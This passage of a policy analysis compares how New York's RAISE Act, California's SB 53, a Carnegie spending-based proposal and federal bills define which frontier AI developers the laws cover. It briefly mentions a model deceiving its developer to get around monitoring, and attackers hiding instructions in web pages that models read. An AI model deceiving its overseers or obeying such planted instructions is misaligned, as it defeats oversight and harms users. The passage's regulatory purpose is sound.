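Hochul gave two main reasons for the rewrite. In her approval message, quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". In her public statement, she said that New York and California now had a "unified benchmark" while the federal government lagged behind.

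Neither reason is an argument that revenue is a better measure than spending. The old trigger was specific, with three dollar figures and a formula for calculating cost. Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal that City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes as nearly identical to SB 53, and the revenue test seems to have come in with the rest of that proposal.

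The technology industry had pressed for that package. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, asked Hochul for a veto in June 2025, according to News From The States. By December, lobbyists were arguing for uniform state laws, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported. Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) welcomed the result as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy". Bores had earlier copied a Californian law on technology workers' inventions word for word, and said that companies supported it because it created no additional work for them.

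The sponsors wanted to keep the spending test but gave it up. They accepted most of California's text, and in exchange they kept the 72-hour reporting deadline (California allows 15 days) and got the new oversight office. Bores told City & State that they had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety".

City & State gives two arguments for the spending test that the revenue test replaced. Many AI developers raise large sums from investors long before they have much revenue, and Chinese companies generally have lower revenue than American ones. The first argument is strong, but the second is weaker than it looks, because a Chinese company that trains its models cheaply could fall below a $100 million cost floor as easily as below a $500 million revenue test.

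### What the change gained and lost

Revenue is easier to check than the cost of a final training run. Listed companies publish it, and private ones normally keep accounts that officials could ask to see. Applying the old test would have required the attorney general to know which chips a developer used, when training began, what cloud computing cost at the time and which run was the final one. But the amended Act still depends on the 10²⁶ threshold, so officials must find out how many operations it took to train a model.

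Without the dollar condition, cheaper computing can also no longer reduce the number of models the law covers, because the developer of any model above 10²⁶ operations now has at least the lighter duties.

Companies also gain from having the same test in New York and California, because they need to work out only once whether they are large frontier developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* expects this to ease compliance across states, although the duties still differ. This uniformity may not last, because Arizona's HB 4098 and a bill in Michigan copied New York's old spending test. If either became law, a laboratory with high spending and little revenue could have heavy duties in that state but only light ones in New York.

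The most serious loss from the change is that the act no longer covers developers with powerful models and little revenue. The cost of compliance is a poor reason to exempt them. In the Assembly debate, Bores cited an opponent's estimate that complying with the original bill would take one full-time employee, and a company that can spend $120 million on a training run can afford one more salary. The estimate may be too low, but such a company could afford many times that amount.

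The effect of dropping the distillation rule is harder to assess. The rule would have missed most cheap copies made by outsiders, for the reasons given above, but it could have covered distilled models from the leading laboratories. Those models now count as frontier models only if their own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations, and a distilled model that costs a few million dollars to train will use far fewer.

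On 23 April 2026, less than four weeks after Hochul signed the repeal, the White House issued a memorandum on the "adversarial distillation" of American models. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* recommends that the government follow it with further action on access to advanced chips. The federal policy aims to stop foreign companies from copying American models, whereas New York's rule was meant to make whoever produced a strong copy take precautions before releasing it.

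## California's SB 53 and the $500 million revenue test

The revenue test that New York adopted in 2026 comes from California's SB 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Senator Wiener wrote it as a narrower successor to SB 1047, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed the earlier bill. SB 53 mainly makes developers publish what they do about catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy.

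### Two tiers of developer

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archived copy of the enacted text, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a frontier model (one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations), or has started training a model and intends to use that much computing. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other significant modification by the developer.

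A large frontier developer must also have had more than $500 million in gross revenue, together with its affiliates, in the preceding calendar year, a test that New York later copied. The table shows how the duties differ. Its whistleblower rules come from *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 11 September 2025.

| Duty | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
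|---|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new frontier model | Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and contact details | Also summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The same |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements | About catastrophic risk | Also about following its own safety framework |
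| Protect whistleblowers | Protection for employees who manage safety risks | Also an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes, with a review every year |
| Send the state summaries of risks from using frontier models internally | No | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |

The lighter report contains almost nothing about danger. A small developer could fit it on one page without saying whether the model can help somebody make a weapon. The incident rule is more useful, but it mostly applies after someone has been hurt. For example, a developer has to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) only if the theft leads to death or injury. The developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt,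 but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation but, as in New York, only from large frontier developers.

### How the figure reached $500 million

SB 53 had no revenue test when Senator Wiener turned it into a transparency bill in early July 2025. His press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, described the bill as a requirement for the "largest AI companies", but the bill then measured size only by training compute. Anyone who had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations was a "large developer" and was subject to all of the bill's duties.

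The Assembly committee added a test of $100 million in annual revenue at its hearing on 16 July. In its July analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the committee said the test was meant "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The bill would then have imposed duties only on developers that met both the compute and revenue conditions.

By the September hearing, the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million. The committee's analysis lists the increase among changes made to address opponents' concerns. The same list includes the removal of independent audits, which were to start in 2030, and a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The attorney general also lost the power to update the definition of a covered developer. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also reports that legislators weakened the bill after the technology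 industry lobbied them. The committee still listed the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group as opponents in September, but noted that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest text.

So the fivefold increase was a concession, and the committee did not present it as an estimate of compliance costs or of where danger begins. It can still be defended on cost, because the hypothetical $5 million compliance programme described earlier would take 5% of a company's revenue at the July threshold of $100 million and 1% at the September threshold of $500 million.

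The September changes did not all favour developers. They also created the lower tier, which gave some duties to companies that the July amendment would have exempted completely. For a developer with a model above 10²⁶ operations, the effect depended on its revenue:

| Annual revenue | July amendment | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $100 million | No duties | Lighter duties |
| $100 million to $500 million | All duties | Lighter duties |
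| Above $500 million | All duties | All duties |

### Whose revenue counts, and when

SB 53 does not define "gross revenues". In ordinary use, the term means all the money a company takes in from sales before subtracting costs, so a company can meet the $500 million threshold while losing money. The law does not limit the figure to AI products or to sales in California, so it measures the size of a business rather than how much AI work the business does. A retailer with $50 billion in sales becomes a large frontier developer if it trains one frontier model, even if it never sells access to the model, while a laboratory that earns $450 million entirely from AI does not qualify.

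The missing definition could matter for companies near the threshold. Suppose a developer sells its model through a cloud platform, customers pay $600 million, and the platform keeps 20%. If the developer counts the full price as revenue and the platform's share as a cost, its revenue is $600 million and it qualifies as large. If it counts only what it receives, its revenue is $480 million, which is below the $500 million threshold. Accounting rules normally determine which method a company uses, but the result depends on the contract's terms, which can change.

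"Together with affiliates" means that the developer adds the revenue of any company that controls it, that it controls, or that has the same controller. Control can be indirect, through a chain of other companies. A laboratory with no sales therefore counts as large if it belongs to a car maker with $10 billion in revenue. An investor that does not control the laboratory is not an affiliate, whatever its revenue. SB 53 doesn't define control, so lawyers could argue over whether a shareholder with 30% of the votes and several board seats has it.

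A frontier developer's revenue in one calendar year determines its status for the whole of the next, whatever financial year the company uses. The resulting delay is worst for companies that grow fast. Suppose a frontier developer earns $100 million in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027. Throughout 2027 it has only the lighter duties, because its status depends on its 2026 revenue. If the money comes in evenly, it earns its first $500 million of 2027 by early February, but it becomes a large frontier developer only on 1 January 2028, almost eleven months later. It could release several models in that time without publishing any risk assessments.

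A test based on the latest four quarters would have covered the same company from April 2027. But companies would have to check their status every quarter, and could gain or lose the heavier duties in the middle of a training run. Under the calendar-year rule, a developer knows in January what will apply until December. The delay this rule causes matters more in AI than in a slower-growing industry such as supermarkets, because an AI company's revenue can grow fiftyfold in a year.

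### Keeping revenue below the threshold

The affiliate rule stops the easiest way to avoid the test, which is to put model training in one subsidiary and sales in another. The two subsidiaries' revenue is still counted together because the same parent controls both. The rule is less effective against arrangements between companies that are not under common control.

Licensing can keep a laboratory's revenue below $500 million even when customers spend more than that on its model. Suppose a laboratory licenses its model to an unrelated distributor, which sells $900 million of access and pays the laboratory a third of it. The laboratory would have $300 million in revenue and only the lighter duties. If one owner controlled both companies, the affiliate rule would combine their revenue and make the laboratory a large developer.

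A technology group could also spin off its AI laboratory as a new company and give the shares to its existing shareholders. If no person or group controlled both companies afterwards, the laboratory would no longer have to count the technology group's revenue toward the $500 million test. This would be a drastic way to avoid a compliance programme, and a company that did it would probably have other reasons.

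Developers can more easily change when their revenue is recorded. If a customer pays $60 million in December for a service that runs through the next year, standard accounting defers the revenue, and the seller records it as it provides the service. A developer on course for $520 million could therefore finish the year below $500 million by selling more subscriptions that start in January. Because that revenue counts towards the next year, a growing company can delay the heavier duties for a year but can't avoid them for long.

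A developer is unlikely to turn away much business to stay below $500 million, although some firms have deliberately stayed under size thresholds in other laws. If the heavier duties cost $5 million a year and the company keeps half of each extra dollar as profit, stopping at $500 million is more profitable only if its revenue would otherwise have been less than $510 million. A company with revenue of $1 billion a year takes in that extra $10 million in less than four days. The incentive to stay below the threshold would be stronger if the duties became more expensive, or if a company wanted to keep its risk assessments private for reasons unrelated to cost.

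### What the legislature was trying to measure

The law requires a yearly review of its definitions and directs officials to keep "frontier developer" aimed at companies at the frontier and "large frontier developer" aimed at those that are "well-resourced". The compute threshold is therefore meant to identify advanced models, while the revenue test identifies companies that can pay for the heavier duties.

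Two of the legislature's findings, at the start of the Act, support this reading. One gives the aim as tracking the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The other says that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that additional legislation may then be needed. Legislators would have had no reason to write the second finding if they believed that low revenue meant low risk, so they knew about the gap and left it for a later law.

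The test exempts more companies than the first finding describes. A company with $50 million in revenue and a model above 10²⁶ operations is small but not necessarily behind the frontier. The July version required the attorney general to send the legislature a proposal promptly if the attorney general concluded that poorer or less advanced developers might create substantial catastrophic risk. The enacted review has no such requirement, so the finding remains but no one is responsible for acting on it.

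Revenue is a reasonable measure of ability to pay for companies that sell things, but it misses laboratories that have billions from investors and no sales. A proposed Californian ballot measure was designed to cover such laboratories by using factors such as valuation, capital raised or spending, together with a capability threshold (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026).

The best defence of SB 53 is that low revenue never exempts a frontier developer completely. Even a company with no customers must publish a report when it releases a frontier model, report serious incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk. The state therefore learns that the company exists and should hear about its worst accidents, with very little burden on the company. This is a clear improvement on the July amendment. But the lighter duties don't include a risk assessment, the evidence that would show whether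 small developers had become dangerous enough to need the further legislation.

### Rich developers below the compute threshold

Because SB 53 uses a joint test, even the richest developer has no duties until it crosses the compute threshold. In 2025 this looked like a minor gap, because most people expected the leading models to use more computing each year. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) raised the opposite concern, that more models would cross 10²⁶ operations and the law would reach companies it wasn't written for.

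The gap became much more important in December 2026, when Anthropic stated that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an accompanying article by the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later stages of training. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. He thought a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any training run above 10²⁶ operations, even if it put no limit on the pace of its research. He still called computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement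 learning use a lot of it.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's count included reinforcement learning, as SB 53 requires. A smaller uncertainty is whether Anthropic also counted the computing used to train earlier versions of a model, which SB 53 includes in the total for the modified model. If a developer trains a model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations and then improves it in two further rounds of 2 × 10²⁵ each, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the last version is a frontier model, although no single round reached the threshold of 10²⁶. If Anthropic counted only the latest round, some Claude models could be above the threshold by the law's method.

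Anthropic's revenue is far above $500 million, so it is a large frontier developer if it has trained at least one frontier model. The word "most" allows for exceptions, and in a reply on the same forum page the user Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, were above the threshold. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year and publish any material change within 30 days. It must also send the state its summaries of internal risks and give employees an anonymous channel for their concerns.

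But the law ties nearly all of these duties to frontier models, so they don't reach a Claude model that took fewer than 10²⁶ operations:

| Duty of a large frontier developer | Effect on a model below 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | None. The framework has to cover only frontier models. |
| Report at release, with risk assessments | None. |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | None. |
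| Incident reports | Voluntary. The law encourages them but does not require them. |
| Truthful statements | Limited. The company may not mislead anyone about following its framework, but "catastrophic risk" in the Act comes only from frontier models. |
| Whistleblower protection | Limited. Employees can report breaches of the Act, but the dangers it protects them for reporting must also come from catastrophic risk as defined. |

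Anthropic may well publish safety reports for these models anyway, but SB 53 would not require it to. If no Claude model had ever passed 10²⁶ operations, Anthropic would have none of the law's duties, despite its billions in revenue. The same would be true of a new company that followed the path Kaplan described and stayed below the threshold from the start.

An earlier version of the bill avoided part of this problem. In the July 2025 text, training a single model with more than 10²⁶ operations made a company a large developer, and its duties then applied to all of its general-purpose models. The company could leave models out of its safety protocol if they posed no material catastrophic risk, but it had to explain how it decided this. One large training run would have required Anthropic to report on every new Claude model, including the efficient ones. The September amendments removed models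 below the compute threshold from these duties. That change matters far more to a company like Anthropic than the revenue figure does, though it attracted much less attention.

Anthropic proposes a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers. A revenue test lets legislators lower the compute threshold without putting the expensive duties on start-ups. But both tiers in SB 53 use the same definition of a frontier model, so changing 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would put the lighter duties on every developer above the new threshold. Kumar and Manning's forecast suggests that this could affect a fairly large number of developers. Legislators could avoid this by lowering the threshold for large developers only. They would still need to cut it regularly if efficiency kept improving.

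### The yearly review and the Illinois audits

The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It collected public comments until the end of May 2026, according to its page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The department can only recommend changes, and an ordinary bill that the legislature passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, so even a prompt response would leave the present definitions in place for another year. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* approves of the law's limited scope but says its value depends partly on whether California keeps the definition of "frontier" up to date.

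The law also sets criteria for the department's definition. Developers should be able to work out early and simply whether they are covered, and outsiders should be able to check the answer. The previous year's revenue is simple to determine and known early, but it is harder for outsiders to check because private companies don't have to publish their accounts. Training compute may be even harder to check. Sam McCandlish wrote that people often overestimated the computing behind Anthropic's models, which suggests that outsiders could not tell which side of the threshold those models were on.

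The department must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53. A federal revenue test or compute threshold could therefore shape California's even if Congress left state laws in force.

In November 2026 Newsom's office separately recommended baseline safety standards that "all AI companies must follow", with independent testing throughout training, development and release. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also proposed letting the state order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. If the legislature applied the standards to every company, revenue would no longer decide who has to take precautions. The legislature would then have to face the objection that led it to add the revenue test, because independent testing costs a start-up much more than a one-page report.

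Illinois adopted the same revenue test in SB 315 in July 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) examines its frontier AI law alongside those of California and New York. Illinois also requires large frontier developers to undergo an outside audit every year, much like the requirement that California had dropped. An audit has a large fixed cost, so the case for exempting small companies from it is stronger than the case for exempting them from summarizing tests they have already done. But the audit requirement also makes the $500 million line more consequential, because two developers with equally capable models can fall just on either side of it, and only the one above must let outsiders check its safety work every year.

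## A 2025 proposal to regulate companies by their research spending

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act impose no duties on a company, however rich, until it trains or starts to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. In July 2025, while SB 53 was still before the California Assembly, a Carnegie paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan recommended entity-based regulation, in which traits of the company determine whether a law applies to it. The main trait they suggest is annual spending on AI research and development. Ball, a policy analyst, co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. They limit the proposal to the most advanced general-purpose systems and would still leave a smaller role for rules about particular models and uses.

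### Risks that belong to a company

Some of the dangers the proposal describes have little to do with any particular model. A developer might discover a much better training method and guard it so poorly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models. An unvetted employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Managers might quietly abolish an internal check on risky decisions. A law that only regulates how developers test and release models would not address these dangers.

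Other dangers come from several models working together. Hundreds of small models that divide up a task may be as dangerous as one large model, even if none of them comes near a compute threshold. A capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology could work with a weaker model that has it. When a company uses a model internally, for example to trade on financial markets, the risk also depends on the company's staff and other software.

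These are good reasons to impose duties on the whole company, but weaker reasons to use spending as the trigger. A law could select companies by training compute and still make them protect their secrets. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this, and describe a hybrid in which the law would cover all of a developer's risky activities once the developer trained one model that used more than 10²⁶ operations or cost $100 million. The July 2025 text of SB 53 similarly extended a large developer's duties to all its general-purpose models.

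They defend the trigger by arguing that companies change more slowly than models. They count five to ten American firms at the frontier, and think legislators without technical training can follow changes in those firms and their budgets more easily than changes in how the firms train models. Regulators would also no longer have to decide what counts as a new model. A covered company could report at fixed intervals on major new capabilities in anything it trains, stores or deploys. Such a rule would have covered the 2026 Claude models that took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

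### The comparison with banks and drugs

American law regulates drugs mostly one at a time, but it regulates banks largely as companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute this difference to how the products change. A drug takes years to develop by a process that hardly varies, and once it has shipped, the manufacturer is unlikely to make it more dangerous. Financial products change quickly, and a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. They think AI is more like banking because users keep finding ways around a model's safeguards and attackers hide instructions in web pages that it reads, so the developer has to keep watching for both.

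The comparison works best for models that a company runs itself. An open model is closer to a drug. Its properties at release matter most, because the developer can't monitor or repair the copies people have downloaded.

The banking comparison also gives only limited support for measuring companies by research spending. Officials supervise large banks more closely because a large bank's failure hurts many other people. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the AI equivalent as a system on which hundreds of millions of people and organisations rely, and a user count would identify that system more directly. A laboratory could spend $2 billion a year on research and have no customers. Its collapse would disrupt almost nobody, although a thief could still do great damage with its model.

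### A billion dollars, spent or planned

The proposal's sample definition covers any person or entity that spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Covered research is work intended to develop or train advanced models on large and varied datasets. Its express or foreseeable aim must be a model that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, with reasoning or adaptability at least comparable to a typical human's.

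Because the definition includes the word "plans", it avoids most of the delay in SB 53's revenue test. If a laboratory spent $200 million last year and has budgeted $3 billion for this year, the definition covers it in January, before it trains anything with the money. But planned spending is easier to dispute than actual spending. Directors who wanted to avoid the law could approve $900 million in January and the rest in the autumn.

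Long-term contracts would be useful evidence against them. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic had disclosed about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. But that total covers about two decades and does not separate research from serving customers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the text only as an illustration. Legislators could change the dollar figure, count only spending on computing, or set several conditions and cover companies that meet all of them or any one of them. Counting only computing would be simpler and would still include the largest expense. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* found that computing cost Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai more than everything else combined. But counting only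 computing would understate the research spending of a company that spent heavily on scientists or expert-written data.

### Experiments and final training runs

A developer's total research spending covers much more than the price of one training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much three companies spent on the final runs that produced their released models. For MiniMax and Z.ai, they took total spending on research computing from the companies' stock-market documents, then priced the final runs with the same formula used above for SB 1047. For OpenAI, they used an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, based on press reports of documents the company had shown investors.

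| Company | Period | Spending on research computing | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The companies spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data and models they never released. The percentages are rough. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train, and without the Hailuo models its share drops to about 12%. But even if every share in the table were doubled, final runs would account for less than half of the spending.

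Total spending on research computing is a more useful trigger than spending on final training runs when the share that goes to final runs changes. If that share stayed constant, it would hardly matter which figure a law used. At OpenAI's 2024 share, $1 billion of research computing corresponds to about $100 million of final runs, the same amount as SB 1047's floor for a single model. But according to Epoch AI, the final run for GPT-5 used less computing than the one for GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's spending on research computing was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Final runs alone would have suggested that OpenAI was scaling back during this expansion.

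Companies spend on research before they have a model to sell, so a spending test also covers well-funded laboratories with no sales, which a revenue test misses.

But the same figures also suggest a weakness in the proposal. Experiments mostly produce knowledge, which is hard to keep secret, and Denain and Wu note that a competitor who learns what worked could get the same result for a fraction of the cost. If copying were easy, companies behind the frontier should spend a larger share of their budgets on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

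Ball and Ramakrishnan's claim that company traits change slowly may hold for the list of leading firms, but it does not hold for their budgets. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The 2026 figure includes computing for both research and customers. Anthropic would probably have fallen below the $1 billion threshold in 2023, when it was already a leading developer.

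A follower that started from Z.ai's $216 million and quadrupled its spending every year would also pass the spending threshold in a little over a year. Legislators would therefore have to raise the threshold regularly to keep the law focused on frontier companies, as they would with a compute threshold. Revising a spending threshold would be easier, though, because officials could compare a handful of budgets instead of judging how efficient training had become.

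### Anthropic's two sets of figures

Anthropic published its own proposal, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), on the same day as the Carnegie paper. Its two example cutoffs are annual revenue of around $100 million and research or capital expenditure of around $1 billion a year. The company said it had discussed these figures internally, and it invited start-ups to comment. It did not make clear whether legislators should pick one measure or cover any developer that met either.

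If meeting either threshold were enough, most companies would reach the revenue one first. Anthropic had about $4.5 billion in revenue in 2025 and spent about $4.1 billion on research computing, according to Epoch AI. A smaller company with the same proportions would reach $100 million in revenue when its research computing cost about $91 million. The $1 billion alternative would matter only to developers that spent more than ten times their revenue on research, in practice laboratories that have hardly started selling. A revenue test would miss these companies, so the alternative is worth having even if it rarely applies.

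Anthropic (2026) revised the figures in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. The framework would cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The revenue threshold is five times the earlier one and counts only income from AI, which would exclude the retailer with large sales and one experimental model. Capital expenditure is no longer part of the test. The spending condition adds only developers that exceed the spending threshold but not the revenue threshold. The FRONTIER Act, the first federal bill with a spending test, also combines spending with revenue.

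### Dividing research among several companies

A developer could try to stay below $1 billion by dividing its research among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text has no affiliate rule, but they reply that American law already has ways to deal with this:

- Veil piercing allows a court to make the owners of a company pay its debts if they have abused its separate legal status.
- Substantive consolidation allows a bankruptcy court to pool the assets and debts of related companies.
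- The integrated-enterprise test in labour law treats several companies as one employer, depending on how far they share operations, management, ownership and control of labour relations.
- Common-control tests in banking law treat one company as controlling another if, for example, it holds 25% of a class of voting shares or chooses most of the directors.

Veil piercing and substantive consolidation are poor tools for this purpose. Courts use them sparingly, and usually after something has gone wrong, whereas a developer needs to know in advance whether it is subject to the law. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), which Ball and Ramakrishnan cite, a man had divided a taxi business into ten companies with two cabs each. New York's highest court held that this was not enough to make him personally liable for an accident.

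The integrated-enterprise and common-control tests are more suitable because a legislature can write them into the definition of a covered developer. A 25% rule would also settle whether a shareholder with 30% of the votes controls a company, a question SB 53 leaves open.

Ball and Ramakrishnan add that an attempt to cheat would be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier. This argument is convincing for a laboratory that suddenly splits into three, but less so for arrangements that have ordinary business reasons.

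Joint ventures are one such arrangement. If two companies jointly own a laboratory that spends $1.2 billion, the laboratory passes the test by itself. But if each company spends $800 million in its own laboratories and they share the results, a common-control test does not add their budgets together, because neither company controls the other. Casper and colleagues' rule would add them, because it treats companies that formally collaborate on a model as one developer.

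Cloud partnerships are easier to handle, at least when the laboratory pays a normal price. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic has also agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year for data-centre capacity. The part of that rent that pays for research counts towards Anthropic's research spending, whoever owns the chips.

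Free or discounted computing makes a laboratory's spending hard to measure. Suppose a cloud company owns 15% of a laboratory's shares, but doesn't control the laboratory. It gives the laboratory $600 million of computing, and the laboratory spends $700 million of its own money. The laboratory's accounts might show only the $700 million. If the law valued all computing at market prices, as SB 1047 would have done, the total would be $1.3 billion.

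When a company has a foreign parent, the main problem is getting evidence of the parent's research spending. A common-control test can include that spending if the law counts spending worldwide, but the records may be in a country that won't help American officials get them. Stock-exchange disclosure rules sometimes solve this, as they did for MiniMax and Z.ai when they listed in Hong Kong. A private parent could refuse to share its financial records, and the American regulator could do little except fine its local subsidiary or restrict its sales.

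### Dangerous models from small developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan are more concerned about the objection that dangerous capabilities might spread to developers far below any spending threshold. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best open models had been only about four months behind the best closed ones since January. MiniMax, which releases models that others can download, spent about a seventh of $1 billion on research computing in the year that Denain and Wu examined.

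Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach might then be inadequate and that they have no very good answer. If only a manageable number of smaller firms were dangerous, a separate company-based regime might cover them. If too many were dangerous, governments might restrict who could possess or use powerful models, but this would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close international cooperation. They are more confident about large investments in protecting critical infrastructure. They would still regulate the leading firms, because the newest models would create their own risks and governments would need to understand them.

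Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubts that the number of leading firms will stay small, and expects many more companies to produce frontier models if progress stops depending on ever larger pre-training runs. So far, spending has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their computing faster than the industry as a whole. But a few firms could keep making the expensive discoveries while many others copy them cheaply. In that case, a spending test would cover the companies most likely to discover a dangerous new ability, and governments might have only a few months to prepare before anyone could download a model with the same ability.

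### Defining and auditing research

Research spending is easier to define than training compute in one respect, because nobody has to assign it to a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a large model that helps to invent a more efficient design, which the developer uses to train a second model below the compute threshold. Legislators would have to decide whether the first model's compute counts towards the second model's total, whereas a spending test would include what the company spent on both.

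It is difficult to separate research from everything else an AI company does, because the same chips can run experiments and answer customers' questions at different times of day. Anthropic reported $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). By the estimates for 2025, about 60% of its computing bill went on research and 40% on serving customers, but the split may have changed since. Research also becomes harder to separate from other work as models do more of it. The computing is a research expense when an Anthropic employee asks Claude to write training code but not when a customer asks for similar code, and only the company's internal records can distinguish the two.

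Whether a company crosses the threshold can also depend on how it accounts for hardware. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) uses three methods to estimate a model's cost, one of which spreads the purchase price of the chips over time. Suppose a company buys $3 billion of chips for research and expects them to last four years. Its research spending is below the threshold at $750 million a year if it spreads the cost, but above it at $3 billion in the first year if it doesn't.

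Figures for research spending can be confusing because they treat the cost of computing hardware differently. News reports put part of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 at $1 billion after the company had spread the cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed the period was two years, so it counted $2 billion. Z.ai's published figure leaves out the hardware it owns. Anthropic's 2025 proposal avoided the problem by including capital expenditure, but that could also count data centres that a developer builds to rent to others.

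The accounting rules would not change the result for the largest companies. Outsiders don't know how much of Google's and Meta's computing goes to frontier AI. Epoch AI's first guess is roughly half at each, but both companies are far above $1 billion on any plausible split. Anthropic would have passed $1 billion in the first half of 2026 even if research had been only an eighth of its computing bill. The rules matter for companies near the $1 billion threshold, few of which are likely to be at the frontier.

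The clearest advantage of a spending test is that it is easier to audit than a test based on training cost. Accountants already check the research costs of listed companies, and they can trace payments to suppliers and staff. The cost of a single training run is much harder for outsiders to estimate. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 chips, a run of 90 to 165 days and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The lowest values give a total of $130 million, and the highest give almost $1.2 billion. An inspector with access to OpenAI's records could make a much better estimate, but would need technical knowledge that few regulators have.

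Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would have to be revised before anyone could audit it, because it depends on what a developer aims to build and how that compares with human thought. A legislature could instead list the expenses that count and set rules for counting shared staff, donated computing and purchased chips. It would also have to require private companies to file accounts. A sensible rule would require an audited statement from any developer that spent more than half the $1 billion threshold, so that companies just below the threshold could not classify their own spending and report nothing.

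## The FRONTIER Act's combined test of revenue and spending

The FRONTIER Act, the first federal bill with a spending test, grew out of a draft that had none. In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, a text for comment before a bill is introduced. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Other critics had a narrower complaint about whom it covered.

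### The June draft and laboratories without revenue

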